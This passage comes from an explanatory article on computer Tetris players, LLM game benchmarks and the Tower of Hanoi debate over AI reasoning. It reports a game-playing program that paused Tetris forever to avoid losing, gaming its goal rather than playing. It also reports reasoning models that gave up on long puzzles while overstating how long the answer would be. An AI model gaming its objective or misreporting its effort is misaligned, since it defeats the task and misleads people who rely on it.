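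Without the noise, the curves can narrow too soon around mediocre weights. Szita and Lőrincz ran each version of their experiment only once, because the project took a month of computing. Thiery and Scherrer repeated each version ten times. Without noise, the final programs cleared between 100 and 3,000 lines. With constant noise, all ten cleared between 100,000 and 200,000. Noise that shrank over time produced the best program, which cleared about 240,000 lines, but also some that cleared only about 5,000.

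Szita and Lőrincz's best program averaged 350,000 lines on a 10×20 board under the simplified rules. It had 21 weights, most of them for the heights of individual columns and the height differences between neighbouring columns. Dellacherie's program, with six hand-set weights, did far better, which suggested that the choice of features was limiting the method's performance.

Thiery and Scherrer therefore used the cross-entropy method to tune the weights for Dellacherie's features, which raised the average from 5.2 million to 17 million lines. They then added two features, the number of rows that contain a hole and the number of full squares above holes, and reached 35 million. They estimated that the program would clear at least 910,000 lines under the original rules. Better features helped much more than better tuning. With the same method and rules, replacing the 21 older features with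 Dellacherie's six multiplied the score by nearly 50, while tuning Dellacherie's weights automatically only tripled it.

### Approximate dynamic programming

The cross-entropy method looks only at the final score of a game. Dynamic programming also uses what happens along the way, by assigning each board b a value V(b), the number of lines that a perfect player could expect to clear from there. The values satisfy the equation

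V(b) = average over the next piece of max [lines cleared now + V(b′)]

where b′ is the board after a placement and the maximum is over all placements. A program that knew V could play perfectly by always choosing the placement with the largest sum in the brackets. But a standard board has about 10<sup>60</sup> configurations, so no computer can store a value for each. Researchers instead approximated V by a weighted sum of features, and for years their programs did badly.

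Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, suggested that methods based on approximating V do worse because they have to predict how long the game will last. This is much harder than ranking a few placements correctly, which is all a program has to do to choose well. In their comparison on a 10×10 board, with the same nine features for choosing moves, a method based on approximating V cleared about 400 lines and the cross-entropy method cleared 3,000.

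Their own method uses one set of weights to estimate values and another to choose placements. It takes a large sample of boards, tries every placement on each, plays on for a few moves and adds the estimated value of the board it reaches. It then searches for the placement weights whose choices fall least short of the best placements by these estimates. The method raised the average on the small board to 4,300 lines, and the best weights it found for the 10×20 board cleared 51 million under the simplified rules. It reached about the same average level as the cross-entropy method with roughly a sixth as many simulated moves. But its sample boards came from games played by Thiery and Scherrer's program, which gave it an advantage from the start.

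The record program has nine weights, and the one for holes is positive, at +2.03. This mainly makes a second hole in the same row lower the score less than the first. Although the weight looks like a mistake, holes still lower the score overall, because the weight for rows containing holes is −9.48 and holes also add transitions, which the formula penalises.

### Why the records are hard to compare

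All the results in this table are for a 10×20 board.

| Program | Source of the weights | Rules | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellacherie | Trial and error | Original | 660,000 |
| Dellacherie | Trial and error | Simplified | 5.2 million |
| Szita and Lőrincz | Cross-entropy | Simplified | 350,000 |
| Thiery and Scherrer | Cross-entropy | Original | At least 910,000 |
| Thiery and Scherrer | Cross-entropy | Simplified | 35 million |
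| Gabillon and colleagues | Approximate dynamic programming | Simplified | 51 million |
| Böhm and colleagues | Evolutionary algorithm | Next piece visible | 480 million |

The last program has the highest score, but it could see both the current piece and the next one, so the score doesn't show that its formula was the best.

The order of the pieces matters even more. Many modern versions of Tetris use a "7-bag", which deals all seven shapes in random order before any shape repeats. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program by Gabillon and colleagues clears 4,300 lines on a 10×10 board when every piece is independently random, and about 251,500 with a 7-bag. With a sequence of S and Z pieces designed to defeat it, the program clears 75. Some sequences of S and Z pieces defeat every player. Independently random pieces will eventually produce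 one of these, so every game played with them must end.

Luck also makes scores hard to compare. When Chen and colleagues tested one set of weights in 10,000 games on the small board, the average was 5,152 lines and the standard deviation was 5,138. With so much variation, an average over ten games has a margin of error of about 60%. They also played ten games on the large board with the weights behind the 51-million record. The average was 75 million, but ten games are too few to show that the true average is higher than 51 million.

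### Learning Tetris from the screen

Reinforcement learning can now learn Tetris quickly if people supply the features. Chen and colleagues gave a learning program the nine features that Gabillon and colleagues had used, along with a list of legal placements. The program became more likely to choose placements that had turned out better than expected. After 61,440 moves, which took less than three minutes in one run, it cleared an average of 3,829 lines on a 10×10 board. Without further training, it cleared about 14 million lines on a 10×20 board.

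Learning Tetris from the screen has been much harder. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) showed that a neural network could learn several video games from raw pixels, but in 2019 Algorta and Şimşek found no deep-learning program that played Tetris well from raw input. The programs they cite cleared a couple of hundred lines at most.

A program learning Tetris gets almost no useful feedback at first, because random moves rarely complete a row. If it also has to press the buttons, placing one piece takes dozens of frames, and completing a row depends on many earlier presses. A hole may do no harm until much later, when it is hard to tell which move caused the harm. Dellacherie's formula avoids these problems by penalising a hole as soon as it appears.

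*I Built the First Purely Learned Frame-by-Frame Tetris AI*, by a programmer who writes as Stat Phantom, describes a recent attempt to play the Nintendo version with pixels as input and button presses as output. Stat Phantom first tried a single network four times, and each time its play improved for a while and then collapsed. Stat Phantom then divided the task between two networks. One chose a target position for each piece, and the other pressed the buttons and earned a reward for moving the piece closer to the target. At its peak, this system cleared an average of 58 lines per game, and in its best game it reached level 21.

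By then, only about 0.1% of pieces reached their targets, most of which were buried inside the stack. The first network was rewarded for cleared lines whether or not its targets were useful, so its training did not favour sensible ones. In an earlier run with a penalty for missed targets, pieces usually landed on target, but the system never got beyond level 2. That run also used smaller networks, so the penalty may not be the only reason.

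These results are self-published and come from single runs. Stat Phantom compared the button-pressing system with a program that chose from a list of about 40 placements. That program averaged about 210,000 points, while the button-pressing system's average peaked at about 13,600. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning to move the pieces, which people also have to do. Willis Gibson cleared 1,511 lines in the same Nintendo game.

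General methods do better when they can plan with known rules. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) reports that a program combining learning with search came very close to the maximum score its designers had set. But Tetris Block Puzzle is a different game from Tetris, and its pieces don't fall.

### Hard to play perfectly, easy to play well

Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell (2003) studied perfect play in *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate*. They proved that clearing as many lines as possible is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable, even when the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance. Keeping the stack within nearly twice its lowest possible height is also NP-hard. Since knowing the pieces in advance should only make the game easier, they took this as a sign that ordinary Tetris is hard too.

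Other researchers have since shown that much simpler versions are also hard. *Tetris is NP-hard even with O(1) rows or columns* (2020) proves that fixing the board's width or height doesn't make the problem easy. *Tetris is Hard with Just One Piece Type* (2026) proves that, under the standard modern rotation rules, the problem remains hard when all the pieces have the same shape, unless that shape is the O.

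These proofs concern the worst case. They allow the game to start with a board full of awkwardly arranged squares, whereas a normal game starts with an empty one. The starting board can affect how hard the problem is. For example, if every piece is an I and the top three rows start empty, the 2026 paper gives a fast method for determining whether the player can survive. The proofs also need boards that can grow without limit in at least one direction. A 10×20 board has a fixed number of configurations, so intractability in the technical sense doesn't apply to it, although 10<sup>60</sup> configurations are far too many to check.

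A program also doesn't have to find the best move to survive for a long time. Algorta and Şimşek describe an analysis of how many placements are worth considering at each turn. Typically, 17 are available. If one placement is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one, the program can reject the worse placement without knowing the features' exact weights. This leaves a median of three placements. A stronger version of the test typically leaves just one, which makes the choice easy.

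Nobody knows how close the record program is to perfect play. Algorta and Şimşek say that experts without time pressure would do far better than any existing program, but they give no scores for such players. A game of 51 million lines takes about 128 million pieces, and a person placing one every second without a break would need four years.

### The program that pressed pause

Tom Murphy wrote a much more general program for many Nintendo games, which he described in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). It examined a short recording of a person playing and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up. Murphy didn't tell it the rules or the goal of any game.

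Some of these numbers measure progress only when read together, like the hours and minutes on a clock. 2:01 is later than 1:59, even though the minutes have gone down. Similarly, a player who starts a new level has made progress, even if the position within the level returns to zero. Murphy's program found such combinations, then tried sequences of button presses in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, looking for sequences that would increase the combined values.

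This method worked well on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, where progress mostly means moving to the right. In Tetris, the program stacked pieces badly, then paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it and never resumed. Losing would have lowered the numbers the program was meant to increase, and pausing kept them from falling. Pausing was a good way to meet that goal, but the goal was different from playing Tetris well.

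### What nine weights can do

Unlike Murphy's program, the record program plays Tetris extremely well and can't play any other game. People chose its features, wrote the code that lists the placements and decided that the goal was to clear lines. Even a small change in that goal could be a problem. Many versions of Tetris give extra points for clearing four lines at once, and Algorta and Şimşek think a weighted sum is probably not the best formula for those versions.

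An average of 51 million lines therefore shows that a computer can play Tetris extremely well without general intelligence, at least when it receives the board as data and isn't under time pressure. If a more general system plays badly, the reason can't be that Tetris requires a kind of intelligence no computer can have.

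## How language models play Tetris

LLMs are far more general than the programs that hold the Tetris records, since a single model can translate a letter, write software and attempt a game. Most play Tetris badly when they have to choose each move themselves, but they play much better when they write a program that chooses the moves. Their results depend heavily on the form in which they receive the board and the kind of answer they have to give.

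### Playing from screenshots

*Putting multimodal LLMs to the Tetris test* describes how two researchers tested three models that accept images in early 2024. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-1.5-13b, a small open model. In the single-action version, a model received a screenshot, named one action, such as "move right", and then received a new screenshot. In the multiple-action version, it gave all its actions for a piece at once, ending with the drop. Some prompts included two examples of good play, and some used chain of thought, which required the model to write out an analysis of the board and its options before answering.

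GPT-4V did not complete a single row in 60 games, and Gemini Pro Vision managed it only twice in 200. The researchers therefore counted how many pieces a model placed before the game ended. Random moves place about 11.5. *models playing tetris*, the page that accompanies their code, gives these averages:

| Model and version | Basic prompt | With examples | Chain of thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
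| GPT-4V, single action | 13.2 | – | 13.1 | – |
| GPT-4V, multiple actions | 19.6 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemini, single action | 14.4 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemini, multiple actions | 11.1 | 19.5 | 11.8 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA, multiple actions | 8.6 | – | 10.7 | – |

Even the best average, 21.2 pieces, takes little skill. Apart from the long I piece, every piece is at most two rows high and three columns wide when it lies flat. A player who never looked at the stack could build three piles side by side and place nearly 30 pieces before running out of room. One reader suggested this as the best strategy for a model that is effectively blind. GPT-4V tended to do something similar without being told to, building two towers and avoiding the middle.

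The researchers later tried newer models with the basic prompt, for ten games each. GPT-4o placed an average of 20.4 pieces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.1 and Claude 3 Opus 17.5. The results table labels these figures "Average lines cleared", but its figure for GPT-4V, 19.6, is the number of pieces that model placed with the basic prompt.

In a prediction market called *Will a prompt for Tetris be found*, traders bet on whether anybody would find a prompt that got GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision past 50 pieces on average. A model would have had to complete rows to reach this target. At one point the market probability was 27%.

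### Where the moves go wrong

A model playing from screenshots has to read the board, recognise the falling piece, work out where it should go and turn that plan into key presses. A mistake at any of these stages can spoil the move.

The models' written analyses suggest that they struggled with the first two stages. GPT-4V and Gemini often recognised that the board was empty, nearly full or stacked on one side. But they missed the small gaps where a piece would fit, and they often misidentified the falling piece, although the researchers did not count how often. LLaVA could barely follow the instructions. Neither giving all the pieces the same colour nor shrinking the board to 10×10 seemed to help.

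Another reader gave GPT-4 small boards as text, with one symbol per square. GPT-4 could then predict where an S piece would land, more reliably if it first picked out the rows that mattered. It still made mistakes, such as putting part of the fallen piece a row too high. So GPT-4 probably had trouble reading the picture, but it had other problems too.

GPT-4V placed 19.6 pieces when it gave all its actions at once and 13.2 when it gave them one at a time. The researchers had expected the single-action version to be easier, because the model gets a new picture after every action. A reader suggested two possible reasons for the result. A piece that moves partway down before it goes sideways can catch on a ledge, and a model that gives all its actions at once can work from the piece's starting position instead of having to find the piece again in every picture.

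Changing the prompt can change which model plays better. In the multiple-action version, GPT-4V beat Gemini by 8.5 pieces with the basic prompt, but Gemini won by 3 pieces when the prompt included examples. The researchers had chosen those examples mostly by testing them on Gemini, which was free to use.

### Replacing the picture with text

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test, in which 13 models played six games, including Tetris. Their paper, *lmgame-Bench*, passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The longer 2025 version, *LMGAME-BENCH*, compares each model's play with and without a harness.

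Without the harness, a model receives a screenshot of the Tetris game. The harness's perception module replaces the screenshot with a text table of the squares, taken directly from the game software. Its memory module supplies recent positions and moves, with a short comment on what to learn from them. OpenAI's o3 wrote these comments for all the models, so every score with the harness depends partly on o3.

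A model scores one point for each piece it places and ten for each row it completes. Random play scores 10.2.

| Model | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (one run) | 31.0 | 42.0 |
| o1 (one run) | 13.0 | 35.0 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | – | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3 | 14.7 |
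| DeepSeek R1 | – | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | – | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.7 | 10.3 |

Three of the models accept only text, so they have no score without the harness. For the other ten, the harness raised the average score from 15.5 to 21.1. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if the harness had no effect.

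Almost all of the gain came from o1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved by 10 to 22 points each. The other six models gained about a quarter of a point on average, and three of them did slightly worse. Since the text version barely helped these six, reading the picture was probably not their only problem.

The paper doesn't show which module caused the difference in Tetris, because it tests the modules separately in only two other games. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, perception mattered more than memory. It raised o4-mini's score from 1.3 boxes to 5.3, while memory alone left it at 1.3. In the number puzzle 2048, Llama 4 Maverick gained more from memory than from perception. Hu, Huo and colleagues also report in *Lmgame Bench*, the slides for a talk about the project, that Gemini repeatedly misread even simple boards when given them as images.

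Two of these models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also took the 2024 test, where they averaged 20.4 and 19.1. When they played from screenshots in Hu and colleagues' test, they scored 14.7 and 12.3, even though the newer scoring system gives extra points for completed rows. The scores can't be compared directly, because the two tests used different prompts and software, and possibly different versions of the models.

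None of the 13 models played well. Even o3's 42 points include at most three completed rows, because four would leave only two points for pieces, and two pieces can't fill four rows. Later models did better on LMGame Bench, the project's online leaderboard, where GPT-5 has 84.3 points with the harness and Grok 4 has 125.7. On a standard board, those scores correspond to roughly three to seven rows per game for GPT-5 and six to ten for Grok 4. Both models are a real improvement on o3, which came out only a few months earlier, but they clear far fewer rows than Dellacherie's program, which clears 660,000.

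Grok 4 and GPT-5 date from the summer of 2025. More recent models may play better, though newer models are not always better at games. In two sets of game ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 is below the older Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Argon is below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Does Tetris go with other abilities?

Hu and colleagues also looked at whether models that do well at Tetris do well at other things. They ranked eight models on 20 other benchmarks and fitted a formula that predicts a model's Tetris rank from its ranks in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. Coding had the largest weight (2.2), followed by mathematics (2.0), and *LMGAME-BENCH* concludes that these two abilities influence Tetris rankings most.

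The evidence for this is weak. The formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models, so it could match them fairly well by accident. An appendix gives another formula that uses general knowledge and puzzle-solving in place of language and physics. Its predictions fit better, but puzzle-solving gets a weight of 6.6, while coding falls to 0.5 and mathematics to almost nothing. Some of the data columns are also probably mislabelled. The printed rankings, in which 1 is best, put Llama 4 Maverick first and o3 last on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, which is the reverse of the expected order.

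Training a model gives more direct evidence, because researchers can see what changes when it gets better at a game. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either Sokoban or Tetris. Their version of Tetris was very simple, with a 4×4 board and two-square blocks that couldn't be rotated. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before training | After Tetris | After Sokoban |
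|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, single squares | 9.0 | 49.5 | 17.6 |
| Tetris, two-square blocks | 4.7 | 14.5 | 5.1 |
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 13.3 | 24.2 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a grid | 9.0 | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| School mathematics, first attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Finding products in an online shop | 7.0 | 13.4 | 19.1 |

Training on one game improved the model's performance on the other and on stacking blocks, a standard planning task. It did not improve school mathematics, and scores for database queries fell. Online shopping scores rose, but the gain was small compared with the effect of the prompt. In these tests, the prompt told the model to write out its thoughts before acting. Without that instruction, the model scored 37.9% at shopping before any training and at most 43.8% after training on Sokoban.

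The 2025 abstract highlights the improvement on other tasks, but the abstract of the peer-reviewed version does not mention it. These results suggest that a model can apply some of what it learns from a simple grid game to similar tasks, but they do not show that learning Tetris makes a model more capable in general.

### Letting the model write the player

Yoko Li, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tried two ways of getting LLMs to play Tetris for her project, TetrisBench. She first gave them the whole board as JSON, a text format for structured data, along with the current piece and the legal placements, and asked for the next move. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Li called the result "terrible". The models' moves were often nonsensical, and Gemini 3 Flash had trouble clearing any lines. They were also slow because they thought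 for so long about each move.

Li then had the models write an evaluation function instead. Ordinary code used the function to score every legal placement and played the one with the best score. In the Hacker News discussion, *Show HN*, she explained that each model starts with one function and can replace it during the game to switch to a strategy that better suits the board.

This worked much better. Li ran hundreds of games for each pair of models, giving both sides the same sequence of pieces. Gemini 3 Pro won 62.0% of its games and revised its function an average of 1.22 times per game. Gemini 3 Flash won 60.3% and made 2.68 revisions per game. Both earned about 110 points per move. A model could therefore win without revising often, and some models kept switching back and forth between strategies.

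These win rates compare the models only with one another, so they depend on the opponents. In January 2026, the title of the Hacker News post gave Gemini Flash a 66% win rate "against Opus". A reader pointed out that 66% was its average against five models, and that it had won 80% of its games against Opus.

Li also let people play against the models. She reports that the models beat most of them, but the best players consistently beat some of the models. In one game, TAFOKINTS, a former competitive player, beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 22,300 points to 15,700. Li says Opus played perfectly for 21 rounds before TAFOKINTS caught up. His stack was uneven, with a bumpiness of 12 to 19, but never had more than one hole.

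Li thinks the models do well on tidy boards and that their functions break down on boards they weren't designed for. Scoring is another possible explanation. Many versions of Tetris give a bonus for clearing four lines at once. Players who want it leave a deep gap at one side for an I piece, which makes the stack uneven without creating holes. If TetrisBench awards points in the same way, TAFOKINTS may have been playing for a bonus that Opus's function undervalued, but one game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

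The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Li published the results on her firm's website, without peer review. The game is turn-based, so the models' slowness doesn't count against them. People may also have lost games because of the interface, like the models in the 2024 test. On Hacker News, a player who claimed to be in the top 10% complained that the random order of the pieces left him without I pieces for long stretches, and that pieces drifted to the left when he turned them, so he kept dropping them in the wrong place. He also asked how the scoring worked. Another former competitive player found the timing of the sideways movement slightly off.

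### Does writing the player count as playing?

Some people on Hacker News thought writing a Tetris program and playing Tetris were different tasks. Dellacherie's case supports this view, since nobody would say he could play as well as his program. Similarly, a model that writes a good evaluation function has shown that it can program, but not that it can keep track of a board and plan its moves.

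Writing a function may also require less originality than it seems. The standard recipe for a Tetris function, which penalizes height, holes and bumpiness, is online, and a model may have learned it there. Hu and colleagues consider contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, negligible in Tetris because there are so many possible boards. That is a good argument when a model has to choose each move itself, but it doesn't rule out that a model learned the recipe for a function.

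The case for saying that a language model plays Tetris when it writes a program to play the game is that results matter more than methods. Somebody who has to sort 10,000 names and writes a program to do it has still done the job. People use tools for many intellectual tasks, and the players that Kirsh and Maglio observed turned pieces on the screen to avoid turning them in their heads. If an AGI met an unfamiliar game and wrote a program that played it well, saying that the AGI couldn't handle the game would be odd. When one commenter wrote that LLMs are not built for such tasks, another replied that humans were not built to play Tetris either. People learn to play it anyway, and a general intelligence should be able to find some way to do so too.

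This is a good reason to credit the models for the program, but they don't deserve all the credit in TetrisBench. Li noticed that direct play was failing and decided to turn the game into a programming task. Her software also listed the legal placements and carried out the moves. A stronger test would give a model the game and a computer, and leave it to work out that writing a program is the best approach.

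Other arrangements give the model even less to do. In an experiment in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026), a search program looks three pieces ahead and scores the resulting boards for height, holes, bumpiness and cleared lines. The model only has to pick one of the program's three best placements. Even a random choice would be one the program rated highly, so a good score would be little evidence of the model's ability unless it was higher than the program's score when playing alone.

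TetrisBench doesn't refute Marcus's claim that LLMs keep no reliable internal record of a game board, because the game software keeps the record and ordinary code works out where each piece would land. Marcus recommends combining LLMs with explicit models, and an LLM that writes such code is close to that combination. But anyone who claims that LLMs can never play Tetris well needs to say whether the models are allowed to write and run programs. If they are, Li's results already count against the claim.

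## Puzzle failures offered as evidence against general intelligence

The best-known dispute about puzzles and AGI also involved the question of whether a model may write a program. It began in June 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

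A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested LLMs that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is also there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

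The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Software checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones both kinds failed almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight disks, and its success rate collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs of people, although the solution takes just 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples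 of larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from.

The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their length limit. They did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because carrying out a known procedure should take less work than discovering one. They concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of tasks. They later presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

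The finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help is weaker than it seems. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example, so the models had probably learned the algorithm in training. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they got the same result with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is to try every possible move and back out of dead ends. Following it still involves a long search, so the lack of improvement is not surprising.

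### What Marcus inferred

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, drew a much broader conclusion. He wrote that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students do it routinely. If expensive modern models can't, he argued, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote". This is a method claim, because Marcus thinks that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kind of data they trained on but allows that other forms of deep learning may eventually succeed. The failures don't support the impossibility claim, since an ordinary program solves the puzzle easily.

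Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that an AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that nobody wants one that makes arithmetic errors just because people do. That is sensible, but it is a stricter standard than matching human ability. By the human standard, a failure that many people share does not disqualify a machine. The models also had to keep track of the disks while writing a list of moves, which is harder than solving a real puzzle, where a person can see the disks.

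Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, called the models' reasoning neither logical nor intelligent. The team bases its argument on that reasoning and on the models' failure to benefit from the algorithm. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the team was not arguing that people have no limits.

One participant in an online debate cited the experiment's finding about algorithms, among many other considerations, as evidence that the chance of AGI within seven years was below 0.1%. An experiment on a few models from one year can't support a figure that extreme.

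### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The paper makes three main objections.

The first explanation is that models ran out of tokens or stopped early. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks but not with 13. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues instead that models cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

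Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end. The first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early can't explain these mistakes. The researchers nevertheless removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results.

Lawsen's second objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original experiment had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. He was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. But the correction does not affect the models' failures with three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved.

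Third, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing what the student understands. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test. It helps Marcus less, because a model that writes a correct program comes close to the combination he recommends. He responds that models do not write code reliably enough.

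### How small errors become a collapse

A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. Suppose that it gets each move right with the same probability, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
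| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time looks competent at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and hopeless with ten, because the longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on ten disks, labelled in a random order so that models could not recite a memorised solution. The models had to give the first part of the move list, and their accuracy collapsed as the required part grew longer. The decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

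A constant error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. Marcus reads Claude's accuracy with seven disks as a little under 80%. If it was 75%, a constant error rate would predict about 56% with eight disks, because the solution has about twice as many moves, but Claude got almost none right. Claude also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. The error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle, or something else was also going wrong.

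Shojaee and colleagues ruled out random token choice as the cause of the collapse. LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, and an unlucky choice could spoil a long answer. When the researchers turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. But a model can still miscalculate moves without this randomness, so the test does not rule out an accumulation of errors.

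If small errors are the problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports success with this approach on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system prompts for one move at a time and chooses it by a vote among repeated answers. This shows that a system built from LLMs can follow a very long procedure accurately, but because people designed the system, it does not show that a model would come up with this method itself.

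### Re-tests of the Tower of Hanoi

Two studies published in 2026 repeated the test. Both included at least one model that Apple had tested and some newer ones, but no models from 2026. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks. They separated wrong answers from unfinished ones containing a claim that the task was too long.

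| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Apple had tested the two models at the top, so Lawsen was partly right to suspect that models stop early. Apple's team analysed only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so it may have left out many of the cases in which a model gave up. But the other four models failed mainly by making mistakes.

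Igbinedion and colleagues also had the models estimate how many tokens their answers had needed. When an answer included a complaint about length, the estimate was about 24% too high on average, and otherwise 19% too low. Training a model on successful solutions without such complaints reduced the behaviour by more than half. Training therefore seems able to change whether a model gives up, which makes giving up poor evidence for a limit of the method.

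Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the others, which often failed from the second level onwards. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems. But almost every model failed at every level of Sudoku, and success at one type of puzzle did not carry over to the rest.

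Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as problems get harder, while pattern matching should collapse suddenly. Their own formula undermines this test. It gives the chance of success as p<sup>L</sup>, where p is the chance of getting one step right and L is the number of steps. Since L doubles with each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi, success falls steeply even if every step involves the same reasoning.

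These results weaken Marcus's inference from Apple's experiment, because failures caused by giving up or by small errors may disappear with better training or step-by-step checking. They do not refute his claim about method, because the models still fail once the puzzle is big enough. Neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

### Coloured grids and a score of 3%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, changed much faster. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. A simple rule might be to fill outlined boxes with red if they contain a dot and with blue if they don't. Real puzzles often combine several rules.

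In April 2025, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published results for two OpenAI models at medium reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3% and o4-mini about 2%. People averaged 60%, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. On the earlier and easier ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 53%. At high effort, both models often returned no answer, so ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard.

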